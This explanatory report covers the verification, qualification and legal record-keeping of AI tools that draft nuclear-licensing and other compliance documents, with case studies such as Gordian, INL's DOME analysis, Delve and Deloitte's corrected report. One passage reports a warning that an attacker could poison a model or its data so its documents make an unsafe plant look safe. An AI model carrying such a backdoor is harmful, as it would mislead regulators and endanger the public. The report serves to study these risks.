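Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every program on a million test cases.

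Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults often came from the same gap in understanding. One task was to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer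 contained several of them.

The experiment covered one small program, mostly written by people with little professional experience, and the researchers cautioned that other applications might give different results. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. The question has become practical again because language models make additional versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many programs from one specification.

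Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers don't rely on chance to make duplicate parts different. They look for ways the parts could fail together and change the design. A compliance team can likewise look for the mistakes its tool is prone to, instead of adding models and hoping that one will detect them.

### Testing the tool on known answers

A known-answer case is a requirement and a set of source documents for which experts have already agreed on the right finding. These cases test the tool, unlike inserted errors, which test the reviewers.

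Showing that a tool has a low error rate takes many test cases. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, calculates that a tool must handle 299 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If the test allows one error, the 1% target requires 473 cases.

These numbers apply only to findings that the tool accepts without referring them to a person. If it refers a fifth of cases, the team would need about 374 cases in total to get 299 accepted ones. The cases must also be independent and typical of the tool's future work. The result holds only for the model version tested. Cases from published licence applications may be misleading if the answers were in the model's training data.

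A random set of cases can miss an unusual mistake. If one finding in 500 depends on the word "biannual", a random sample of 299 cases has a 55% chance of including no such finding. The team should therefore add cases that target likely weaknesses, such as "biannual" and "biennial", double negatives, exceptions to exceptions, and mixed units. Mistakes from earlier projects are a good source of these cases. As with other targeted samples, the results don't directly give the overall error rate.

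### Changing one thing at a time

When several wrong findings have no recorded cause in common, the team can rerun them with one change at a time:

| Change | Likely cause if the findings become right |
|---|---|
| Replace "biannual" with "twice a year" in a copy of the requirement | The model misunderstands the word |
| Use a different skill module | The original instructions are faulty |
| Have a person select the passages | The search or index is faulty |
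| Use a different model | The original model has a habit that the other doesn't share |

Each version needs several runs, because a model's answer can change by chance. If the findings stay wrong with a different model, the original model may still be the cause, since both models could make the same error.

The first change is also useful when nobody knows the right answer. Two wordings with the same meaning should produce the same finding, so if the findings differ, at least one is wrong. Once the team knows that "biannual" is the problem, it can search the text quoted in the trace records' evidence links for every other finding that depends on the word and may also be wrong.

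### Calculations without AI and independent human work

Ordinary software can check parts of a finding without a language model. For R-71, a short program could read the dates in the test log and compare the longest gap with the permitted interval. A gap of two years would exceed a limit of about six months. But if the team lets the language model supply the limit, the program may receive "two years" and approve the log. A person should set the limit, or at least check it against the requirement.

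Tan combined several kinds of check in an analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote the program that defined the spar's shape, and ordinary software accepted it only after it passed 23 checks. Established engineering software calculated the stresses. Some of the stress figures looked favourable, but Tan didn't have enough evidence that the calculation was accurate. Under rules set before the work began, those results went to an engineer for judgment instead of counting as passes. Tan demonstrated the method on a single case and doesn't claim that it proves the wing safe.

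In the most independent check, an engineer reaches a conclusion from the requirement and source documents without seeing the tool's finding or links. An engineer who reads "biannual" correctly would notice the missing tests. People can share misconceptions too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, so it helps if the engineer didn't write the tool's instructions or known-answer cases. A team could also repeat this check on a sample of each kind of requirement to look for mistakes in less critical findings.

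### Tool qualification

Engineers who build safety-critical systems have formal rules for deciding how far to trust their tools. In general, the less anyone checks a tool's output, the more evidence engineers need that the tool works. Collecting this evidence under a recognised procedure is called tool qualification.

In aviation, a standard called DO-330 sets out the procedure. According to Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, a tool needs no qualification if people or other tools fully verify its output. Otherwise, the required level depends on how critical the aircraft software is and what harm the tool could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification* gives the levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

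| What the tool could do | Software level A (most critical) | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team skips other work because of the tool's result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-330 doesn't cover licence applications, but the same distinctions would be useful there. A model that drafts findings can introduce errors, while one that only checks them can miss errors. If the team stops reviewing findings that the checking model has approved, it should require more evidence that this model works.

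The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, similarly proposes that an AI tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified", but should be qualified in proportion to the risk if people rely on its outputs without that check. The studies of shared errors suggest that approval by a second language model shouldn't automatically count as independent verification.

ISO 26262, a standard for cars, requires "confidence in software tools", as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. Engineers consider whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or hide one, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch it. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, also distinguishes tools that could introduce an error into the software from those that could only fail to reveal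 one.

### Why language models are hard to qualify

Conventional tools are easier to qualify because engineers can list what they are supposed to do. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) describes tests for tools that check designs in Simulink, an engineering modelling language. The tests cover the language's basic features and compare the tools' numerical results precisely. No comparable list could cover everything a regulation might contain.

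Charrier (2026) adds in *AI-Based Tooling* that a language model's output is probabilistic, whereas qualification relies on predictable behaviour. Engineers may also not know how the model was trained, how often it misses errors or raises false alarms, or why it gave a particular answer. Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, concludes that a person has to stay involved until the qualification standards change.

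Model updates make qualification even harder. If a provider changes the model every month, a team that wants to show an error rate of at most 1% would need at least 299 successful cases each month. Tan's framework therefore ties any statistical guarantee to a fixed model version and requires new tests after a material change. A team could keep using an older version while it is available, but it would miss the improvements in newer ones.

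More broadly, Tan proposes choosing a form of assurance for each part of the work. Software can accept or reject output that it can check exactly. A statistical test may be enough for a large number of similar tasks, provided the team has reliable answers to test against. An authorised person decides the remaining questions, and some parts of the work continue to use established software or no AI at all. In a licence application, for example, software could check dates and units while an engineer decides whether a safety argument is convincing.

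In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) would vary the safeguards according to how independently the model acts, how much harm an error could do and how easily people can inspect the output. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) recommend validating the tools and training the engineers who use them, but say the effectiveness of these measures still needs testing in practice.

New standards may eventually settle some of these questions. ELISA's workshop slides *AI-based Tooling* (June 2026) list a draft of ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026. Tan describes the aviation standard as covering the development of machine-learning components, so it may help less with a general-purpose model that drafts compliance documents.

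## What laws and professional standards require of the record

Most record-keeping rules predate AI-generated findings, so a compliance team has to work out which ones apply to its work and whether its trace records would satisfy them. The EU's AI Act, the US rules for nuclear plants, the US rules for electronic medical-product records and the standards for financial audits all require records, but of different things.

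### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which puts the system on the market, and by the deployer, which uses it.

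The article doesn't require a link from an output to its evidence. A log for F-1 could contain the time, the model version and any software errors without identifying table 5-3. aai-institute's engineering guidance, *Record-Keeping*, suggests meeting the duty by logging the model's outputs, dataset identifiers, and a run number that lets engineers reconstruct how they built the model. These records could help trace several errors to one faulty dataset, but not to one misread clause.

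Article 12 also has a more detailed minimum list, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. That list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents similar items as the minimum for every high-risk system. A tool that relied on this guide instead of the Act could repeat the error for every system it checked.

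Many web pages still give August 2026 as the starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to two later dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU product-safety laws cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

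A compliance-drafting tool may not be high-risk. The uses in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A tool that drafts a reactor application comes closest to the critical infrastructure category, which concerns safety components in services such as the electricity supply. Under the 2026 amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation, user assistance or efficiency do not qualify.

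An ordinary drafting tool would therefore probably fall outside the duty. A tool sold as a safety check on operating procedures is harder to classify, and a tool that used training records to decide which operators to promote could count as an employment use. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026.

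Under the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A licensing review can easily last longer. National authorities that enforce the Act can obtain the documentation it requires, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can request it from them when they need it for their work.

Even a complete system log may show little about how people used the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to meet Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and the paper proposes a minimum record of how people and AI interact. For F-1, such a record could include who was supposed to check the column headings and whether they did. This is the paper's interpretation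 of Article 12, which does not explicitly require such a record.

### US nuclear quality-assurance records

In US nuclear licensing, the main rule is Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces the text as of August 2026. The rule's 18 criteria apply to activities that affect safety-related functions, from design to maintenance. An applicant may delegate quality assurance to contractors but stays responsible for it, so buying an AI tool would not transfer that responsibility to the vendor.

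Criterion XVII requires enough records to provide evidence of these activities, including the results of reviews, tests and audits, and the qualifications of staff, procedures and equipment. An inspection or test record must identify:

- the inspector or the person who recorded the data
- the type of observation
- the results and whether they were acceptable
- what anyone did about any deficiencies

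Records must be identifiable and retrievable. Appendix B leaves the retention period to the applicant, within the limits of other regulations. The parallel rule for spent-fuel storage, NRC's *§ 72.174 Quality assurance records*, is stricter and requires operators to keep safety records until the licence ends.

NRC inspectors check these records, including suppliers' records. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections that found failures under Criterion XVII, such as the inspections of Oregon Iron Works and the French company Valinox Nucléaire in 2014.

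Appendix B comes closer than Article 12 to requiring evidence links. Documentary evidence for purchased materials and equipment must identify the specific codes, standards or specifications they meet. Criterion III requires applicants to translate regulatory requirements and the design basis correctly into procedures, and the procedures in the coolant example would fail this requirement. Someone other than the original designer must check the design, though both may work for the same organisation. But no criterion requires a link from each conclusion to an exact passage, or mentions prompts or model versions.

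Criterion XVI is the most useful for common-cause errors. For a significant problem, the applicant must determine the cause, act to prevent a recurrence, and report both to management. If the superseded edition of S-40 led to unsafe test intervals, correcting the affected findings one by one would not be enough. The criterion doesn't explicitly require an extent-of-condition review, but without one it would be hard to show that a correction had worked.

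The NRC may soon offer an alternative to these rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a proposed appendix with performance-based criteria and a graded approach, in which the amount of quality assurance depends on the equipment. The NRC describes the new standards as optional. The proposal would also end NRC oversight of suppliers of products and services "when appropriate". If those suppliers included companies that sell AI tools, applicants would have to rely more on their own checks.

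Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026. It was apparently not final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order on faster licensing. That rule lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from government reactor projects. This could save work, but an error in a reused analysis could affect several applications.

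### Electronic records under 21 CFR Part 11

Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations, which dates from 1997, covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as manufacturing records for medicines and data from clinical trials. It usually would not cover a draft finding if no FDA rule requires anyone to keep it.

Part 11 requires companies to validate their record systems and use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. An audit trail here is a log of when operators create, change or delete records, which is narrower than the meaning used in earlier sections. Changes to a record must not hide the earlier information. Companies must keep the log for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

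When someone signs a record electronically, the record must include their printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as "review" or "approval". The signature must be linked to the record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means.

If F-1 were such a record, the log would preserve the change from "met" to "not met". But Part 11 would not require a link to table 5-3 or a record of the passages the model retrieved. It also leaves open whether an AI model that edits a record counts as an "operator", so a company would do better to log the model's edits as it would a person's.

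In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some of the Part 11 requirements on validation, audit trails, copying and retention. Companies must still comply with the rules that require the underlying records.

### Audit documentation

Standards for financial audits require records that an outside auditor can understand. In 2004, the SEC, the US securities regulator, published a text that requires enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The auditor must also document who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

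This standard is now *AS 1215* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. International auditors have a similar test in the standard ISA 230.

A file containing only F-1 and the name of its reviewer would fail this test, because an outsider could not see what evidence supported the conclusion. A link to the design report would help. AS 1215 also requires auditors to identify the documents they inspected and to record information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant issue. Link L-5 in the record of F-1 is an example. But neither standard requires links to exact cells or sentences, and an auditor could meet the test with a clear written explanation.

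US law requires audit firms to keep audit documentation for at least seven years, according to the PCAOB. The Federal Register (2024) reports that the PCAOB also cut the maximum time for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14. For firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, the new limit applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. It applies to all other firms a year later.

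After that deadline, auditors may not delete anything until the retention period ends. They can add material if they record the date, the author and the reason, according to the study guide *3.3 Audit Documentation and Quality Management*. CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2016) describes a PCAOB alert about auditors who improperly altered their documentation in connection with an inspection or investigation. The deadline gives inspectors a fixed point for judging later changes, but a firm would still need a technical safeguard to make secret changes detectable, such as a hash chain with an outside copy of the latest hash.

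### How the four sets of rules compare

The table covers only these four texts. Other parts of the same laws may add duties.

| | AI Act, Article 12 | Appendix B | 21 CFR Part 11 | AS 1215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence links | None | From purchased items to the requirements they meet | None | Evidence must be clear to an outside auditor, but exact passages are optional |
| Process record | Automatic logs of relevant events | Procedures, results and qualifications | Time-stamped log of changes to records | Nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures |
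| Named reviewer | Only for remote biometric identification | Inspector or data recorder for inspections and tests | Signer, where the record has an electronic signature | People who did and reviewed the work |
| Protection against alteration | No specific method | Review and approval of changes to controlled documents | Earlier entries must remain visible | No deletions after the deadline; later additions need a date, author and reason |
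| Duty to look for systematic error | Logs must help to identify risks | Determine the cause of significant problems and prevent repetition | None | None; ISA 530 and similar sampling standards deal with this separately |

None of the four sets of rules in the table requires everything in a trace record. An organisation could meet all four and still lack the exact passages, prompts and search results needed to find a shared cause. It would have to require these itself, or its customers or regulator could require them in a contract or licence.

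### Regulators' guidance on AI

Some regulators have also published guidance on AI, but much of it concerns uses other than drafting compliance documents. The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI in decisions about medicines proposes a seven-step method for judging whether a model is credible enough for a particular use. The draft excludes AI used to write regulatory submissions, provided this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The exclusion may cover a tool that only rewords a report, but might not if the tool misreports a trial result, so a company may not discover that its tool falls outside the exclusion until after an error has occurred.

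European medicines regulators proposed stricter manufacturing rules in a July 2025 draft known as Annex 22. The draft would bar generative AI and large language models from critical tasks. For other tasks, a qualified person would have to make sure the output was suitable for its intended use.

The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, gave more direct guidance on documentation in June 2025, when it published an example of how auditors might use an AI tool and explained what they should document. An FRC review published at the same time found that the six largest UK firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Without such monitoring, a firm can document a tool well and still not know whether its auditors catch the tool's mistakes.

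Audit firms told PCAOB staff that people remained responsible for work done with generative AI and that supervisors should review it as closely as any other work, according to a July 2024 staff report. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI that cover the whole life of a system. The principles are too general to specify the fields of a trace record.

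### Practical objections

Storage is rarely a problem for detailed text records, but people have little time to read them. If a finding has eight retrieved passages of 800 tokens each, they take up about 25 kilobytes. Doubling this to allow for the instructions, answer and review gives about 100 megabytes for 2,000 findings. AI agents that make hundreds of calls per finding would produce much more. The rules partly allow for this volume. Article 12 covers only relevant events and requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, while Appendix B matches the level of control to the equipment's importance for safety.

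Companies also worry about exposing reactor designs, security weaknesses or clients' accounts. The usual answer is to restrict access to the records instead of leaving information out. For example, a company under investigation by the EU's AI Office can see the office's file under negotiated terms that protect other people's business secrets. The office can still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

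Trace records may contain personal data, including reviewers' names and decisions. Under the AI Act, data protection law can override the six-month minimum for deployers' logs. But deleting a reviewer's name may make it impossible to tell who approved a finding. A team can reduce this conflict by using staff numbers in the main record and keeping the list that matches numbers to names separately, with its own access rules and retention period.

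The remaining objection is cost. In its 2026 amendment, the EU accepted that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and it postponed the logging duty rather than removing it. The NRC estimates that its whole licensing proposal could save the agency and industry up to $1.86 billion, but that figure covers many changes besides quality assurance. Neither the amendment nor the NRC's figure shows what evidence links would cost or save. A team could measure this on one project by comparing the time it spends creating and maintaining links with the time the links save when a standard changes or a reviewer finds a shared error.

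## Audit trails in nuclear licensing, security attestation and other compliance work

No public case so far includes a complete trace record for every finding. Several cases, however, show what the statements were linked to, who checked them and how the errors were found.

### The Gordian demonstration

The US Department of Energy authorises its own demonstration reactors on the basis of a safety analysis, but a company that wants to sell the same design needs an NRC licence, which requires different documents. Gordian, the Everstar tool that confused safety limits with operating ranges, was used to convert a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into draft sections of an NRC application (Department of Energy, 2026). An expert then checked the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure.

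The department's announcement describes Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred" and doesn't mention the problem with limits and ranges. A department spokesperson acknowledged the problem to Nuclear News a week later. Neither account gives the number of errors or reports whether anyone searched the rest of the draft for the same mistake, which could recur wherever a source document lists both limits and ranges.

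The fault could also spread to other documents, because the department hopes to use the same modular design for more chapters, quality-assurance documents and fuel-factory licences. If the fault is in a skill module, correcting that module would protect all of these, but a correction might not be enough if the model itself tends to confuse the two kinds of value.

The department plans a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. If the tool records why each discrepancy arose, it could help find shared causes. The department also plans an AI agent that compares drafts with NRC guidance. That agent might miss a figure taken from the wrong column, because a section can cover everything the guidance asks for and still contain the wrong number.

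Gordian also listed information that an NRC application would need but the source documents lacked. The spokesperson attributed the gaps in the draft to the preliminary state of those documents, "not a failure of the tool". Search records could test this explanation by showing whether each missing item was absent from the files or overlooked.

Gordian generated its 208-page document in one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team. That day doesn't include the time experts spent writing the skill modules and reviewing the result, which neither account reports. If careful review took half an hour per page, one person would need 104 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, to review the document. Gordian would still save time, but much less than if only generation is counted.

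Conversions of this kind may become more common under the NRC's October 2026 rule on reusing data from government reactors. Applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). An evidence link for such an application should therefore record which reactor its source describes. Otherwise a figure from the demonstration reactor could appear in findings about a commercial plant with a different limit.

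### The National Reactor Innovation Center's case study

The National Reactor Innovation Center at INL tested a different tool on the first chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter described DOME, a test facility for reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a pre-release Microsoft product that ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. They connected the product to the central database of the center's engineering records so it could use project data as well as uploaded files.

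The evaluation consisted of a comparison with two chatbots, a test of the search settings, and a review by nuclear safety analysts. A companion report by Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) describes the proposed method, and its first version dates from September 2025.

For the comparison, all three systems wrote the section on major structures. The team scored each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

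| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The traceability scores reflect how precisely each tool linked its claims to sources. Claude cited a document and section number for each technical claim. The Microsoft tool named documents in the text but gave no reference list. ChatGPT gave a reference list but did not link individual claims to it.

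In the worst factual error, the Microsoft tool gave the leak limit for the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second. The design document gives 5,500, and no source contained the higher figure. A building tested against the wrong limit could leak at nearly twice the permitted rate and still pass.

These scores are rough because they come from a single section and an evaluation the team describes as qualitative. The comparison changed both the software and the model, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to GPT-4o. Even a section with a perfect score needs checking. Claude's section described a protection system that acts when two out of four channels agree, then placed three channels in separate racks. Both statements may be right if the fourth channel is somewhere else, but a reviewer would have to open the design document to find out.

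The team next varied five search settings, one at a time. With a minimum relevance of 20%, the text included plausible features of nuclear sites, such as decontamination facilities, that had no clear basis in the source documents. At 100%, the text left out specific figures for wind and snow loads. Most settings had only one sample, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But a setting usually applies to a whole document, so a bad choice could cause errors in many sections. Only a process record that includes the settings would reveal that choice.

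The safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter and found a reactor power of 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum that DOME can host, and descriptions of boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which this reactor doesn't use. The AGN-201M pilot also produced descriptions of systems from other reactors. Some passages were left over from the prompts or from conversations between the tool's AI agents.

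Sinha Roy and colleagues grouped the analysts' comments by subject and looked for causes behind them:

| Problem | Suggested cause |
|---|---|
| Too much detail, and key topics missing | The team wrote the prompts without help from safety analysts |
| Parameters missing although the sources contained them | The embedding model could not process tables or images |
| Reactor-physics values missing | Engineers had not yet settled these values |
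| AI agents' conversations in the final text | A limit on turns cut the agents off |
| Repetition and inconsistency between sections | The software's document-validation feature was not working |
| Weak style and technical referencing | Limitations of GPT-4o |

This is the clearest search for shared causes of any case here. The table-reading fault alone could explain missing figures throughout the chapter, and filling the gaps by hand would leave the fault in place for the next document. But the team didn't test its explanations by correcting one cause and regenerating the chapter.

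Two of the worst errors might also have been found by ordinary software that lists every number in a draft that appears in none of its sources. It would have flagged the 10,500 figure, and also the 600 if that came from the model's general knowledge, as one analyst suspected. It would not have flagged the 750 °C in F-1, which came from a real table.

The analysts estimated that the draft would roughly halve the time needed to write the safety analysis. Nobody timed the remaining work, and there was no approved chapter in the same format to compare the draft with. The Department of Energy cites a study by the center as showing that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review by up to 50%, but the case study has an estimate only for drafting.

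Microsoft was due to retire GPT-4o from its government cloud on 31 March 2026, about a month after the case study came out. Anyone testing the suggested causes on that cloud will have to use a newer model, which may make different mistakes.

### The case against generative AI in licensing

The AI Now Institute's call for a ban draws on *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a longer report by Guerra and Khlaaf. The report mainly argues that licensing documents exist because the people responsible for a plant's risks must understand and control those risks. Engineers develop that understanding as they identify hazards, weigh alternative designs and explain why the result is safe. On this view, a tool that produces the documents without the reasoning defeats the purpose of licensing.

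Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that reviewers would catch the errors. A model can write text that looks compliant but contains subtle mistakes, omissions or misread dose limits, and automation bias makes these hard for even experts to find. They argue that checking the text carefully enough to overcome that bias would probably take longer than writing it without AI.

Some of their evidence is dated. They cite a test of short factual questions on which GPT-4o and a Claude model scored below 50%, and a study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. Neither involved licensing documents or current models. A NASA review of proposals to use language models in safety arguments is more relevant. It found no study that compared the costs of different methods or measured how automation affects the people who supervise it.

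Even an AI-generated draft without mistakes could leave an operator with engineers who had never worked through the reasons for a limit and would be less prepared for unexpected events.

Guerra and Khlaaf also point out that nuclear developers have to document everything that goes into a system, but commercial models come from a supply chain of data and human labour that the buyer can't inspect. A process record can identify the model version but not its training data. They warn that an attacker could corrupt a model or its data so that the documents make an unsafe plant look safe.

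The Department of Energy says AI should write drafts and experts should refine and review them, an approach it summarises as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Gordian followed this approach fairly closely, since experts wrote the skill modules and had to think through what each section required. In the reactor center's study, people who were not nuclear safety specialists wrote the prompts, and the analysts found that the result often missed a section's purpose.

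The two sides disagree about whether people learn as much from reviewing a safety analysis as from writing one. No experiment appears to have tested this on licensing work. A developer could test it by having one group of engineers write a section and another review an AI draft of it, then asking both to explain the design limits without the document.

### How the NRC uses AI

The NRC is also using generative AI, mostly to help its staff find and compare information. Its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, started in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, lists SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot as deployed and two other uses as in preparation. Basia Sall told FedScoop in March that these four entries combined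 many smaller uses, most of them pilots. NRC policy is that AI doesn't replace professional judgment.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a set of slides by NRC branch chief Nakanishi, gives the most detailed account. A power uprate is a licence change that lets an existing plant run at higher power. Uprate reviews cover about 120 technical areas and involve 17 technical branches, and the NRC wants to complete them in under 12 months. Staff use versions of SimplifAI that combine fixed rules, a selected set of documents and prepared prompts.

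In one use, the tool sorts the sections of an application into three groups under the NRC's graded approach, which sets how much review each section needs. The prompt includes an instruction to explain each choice and name the criterion applied, so staff can trace each decision to the guidance and check it. An error at this stage could be serious because a section in the wrong group might get less of the human attention that would have exposed the mistake. A fault in the prompt could cause the tool to misplace similar sections in every application.

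The NRC is also working with technical reviewers on prompts that compare an application with earlier ones and with questions the agency has asked before. These comparisons could reveal that several applicants made the same mistake, but they could also repeat a mistake from an earlier review if staff treat the old answer as correct. The slides describe the outputs as "reliable, traceable" but include no error rates. Error rates will become more important because the NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* includes document review among the tasks the agency wants to automate.

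SimplifAI and the reactor center's tool both ran on OpenAI models, so an applicant's tool and the regulator's could miss the same problems. The NRC could ask applicants to name the model used for each draft, then test whether that model and the NRC's own make the same errors.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells compliance software. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company protects data. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on a given date, while a Type II report covers how well those controls worked over a period, usually several months.

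In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver published an analysis of leaked reports. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the group as former customers who compared notes. They alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors. According to *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, only the company's name, logo and signature differed. The group also alleged that all 259 Type II reports showed no security incidents.

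DeepDelver's post *Delve* accuses the company of giving customers evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and of writing conclusions that auditors then approved without real checks. It also alleges that the product contained little real AI. The alleged source of the false evidence is therefore deliberate fabrication rather than a language model's mistakes.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates.

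Identical wording is weak evidence of fabrication, because auditors often use templates and a template can spread a grammatical error to every report. A lack of incidents is also unremarkable in a single report. It becomes more informative across many reports. Suppose each company independently had a 5% chance of an incident that belonged in its report. The chance that all 259 reports would show none is:

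0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017, or about one in 590,000

If each company had a 1% chance, the result would be about 7%, which is quite possible. The result therefore depends on how common such incidents are. A pattern like this justifies an investigation but does not prove what caused it.

The most serious allegation is that the reports contained conclusions and test results before customers had submitted their evidence. A template could explain standard wording, but it would not justify a test result written before the test. A time-stamped log could show whether the evidence or the results came first, if someone outside Delve and the audit firms held a copy or a hash of it.

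Evidence links alone would offer little protection against this kind of fraud. A finding that the board reviews security every year could link to a paragraph in the minutes of a meeting that never happened. An auditor would have to seek evidence outside the file, for example by interviewing directors or collecting system logs directly from the company's computers.

Each customer normally sees only its own report, so nobody reading one report could have noticed that hundreds were alike. A publicly accessible spreadsheet with links to the drafts made the comparison possible. Auditors' professional bodies could make such comparisons routinely by checking a sample of each firm's reports for repeated descriptions, errors and results.

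### PROVE and clinical trials

PROVE, a system for clinical trials published in July 2026, has a more useful format for individual findings. It returns what it checked, what it observed, what it expected and where. An invented finding in this format might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checked | The number of patients in the text matches the results table |
| Observed | 181 |
| Expected | 118 |
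| Location | Section 11.2, second paragraph; table 14-1, row "treatment group" |

A reviewer can see the disagreement without reading an explanation, then open both places to decide which number is right. In the same format, F-1 would need an expected maximum beside the observed 750 °C. A reviewer who saw "expected: at most 750 °C, design report, column 'safety limit'" would be more likely to notice the mistake.

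The format also makes related findings easier to group. If forty findings have the same wrong expected value, sorting by that field will bring them together.

### Deloitte Australia's corrected report

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consultancy Deloitte produced the review under a contract worth about A$440,000. Its criticisms included a lack of traceability between the system's rules and the legislation behind them.

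The review also had traceability problems. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found about twenty errors, including references to academic works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to the Associated Press, the first clue was a book attributed to a law professor whose work Rudge knew. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside the professor's field.

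Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to refund part of its fee. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version with a disclosure that the work had used tools based on GPT-4o. The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

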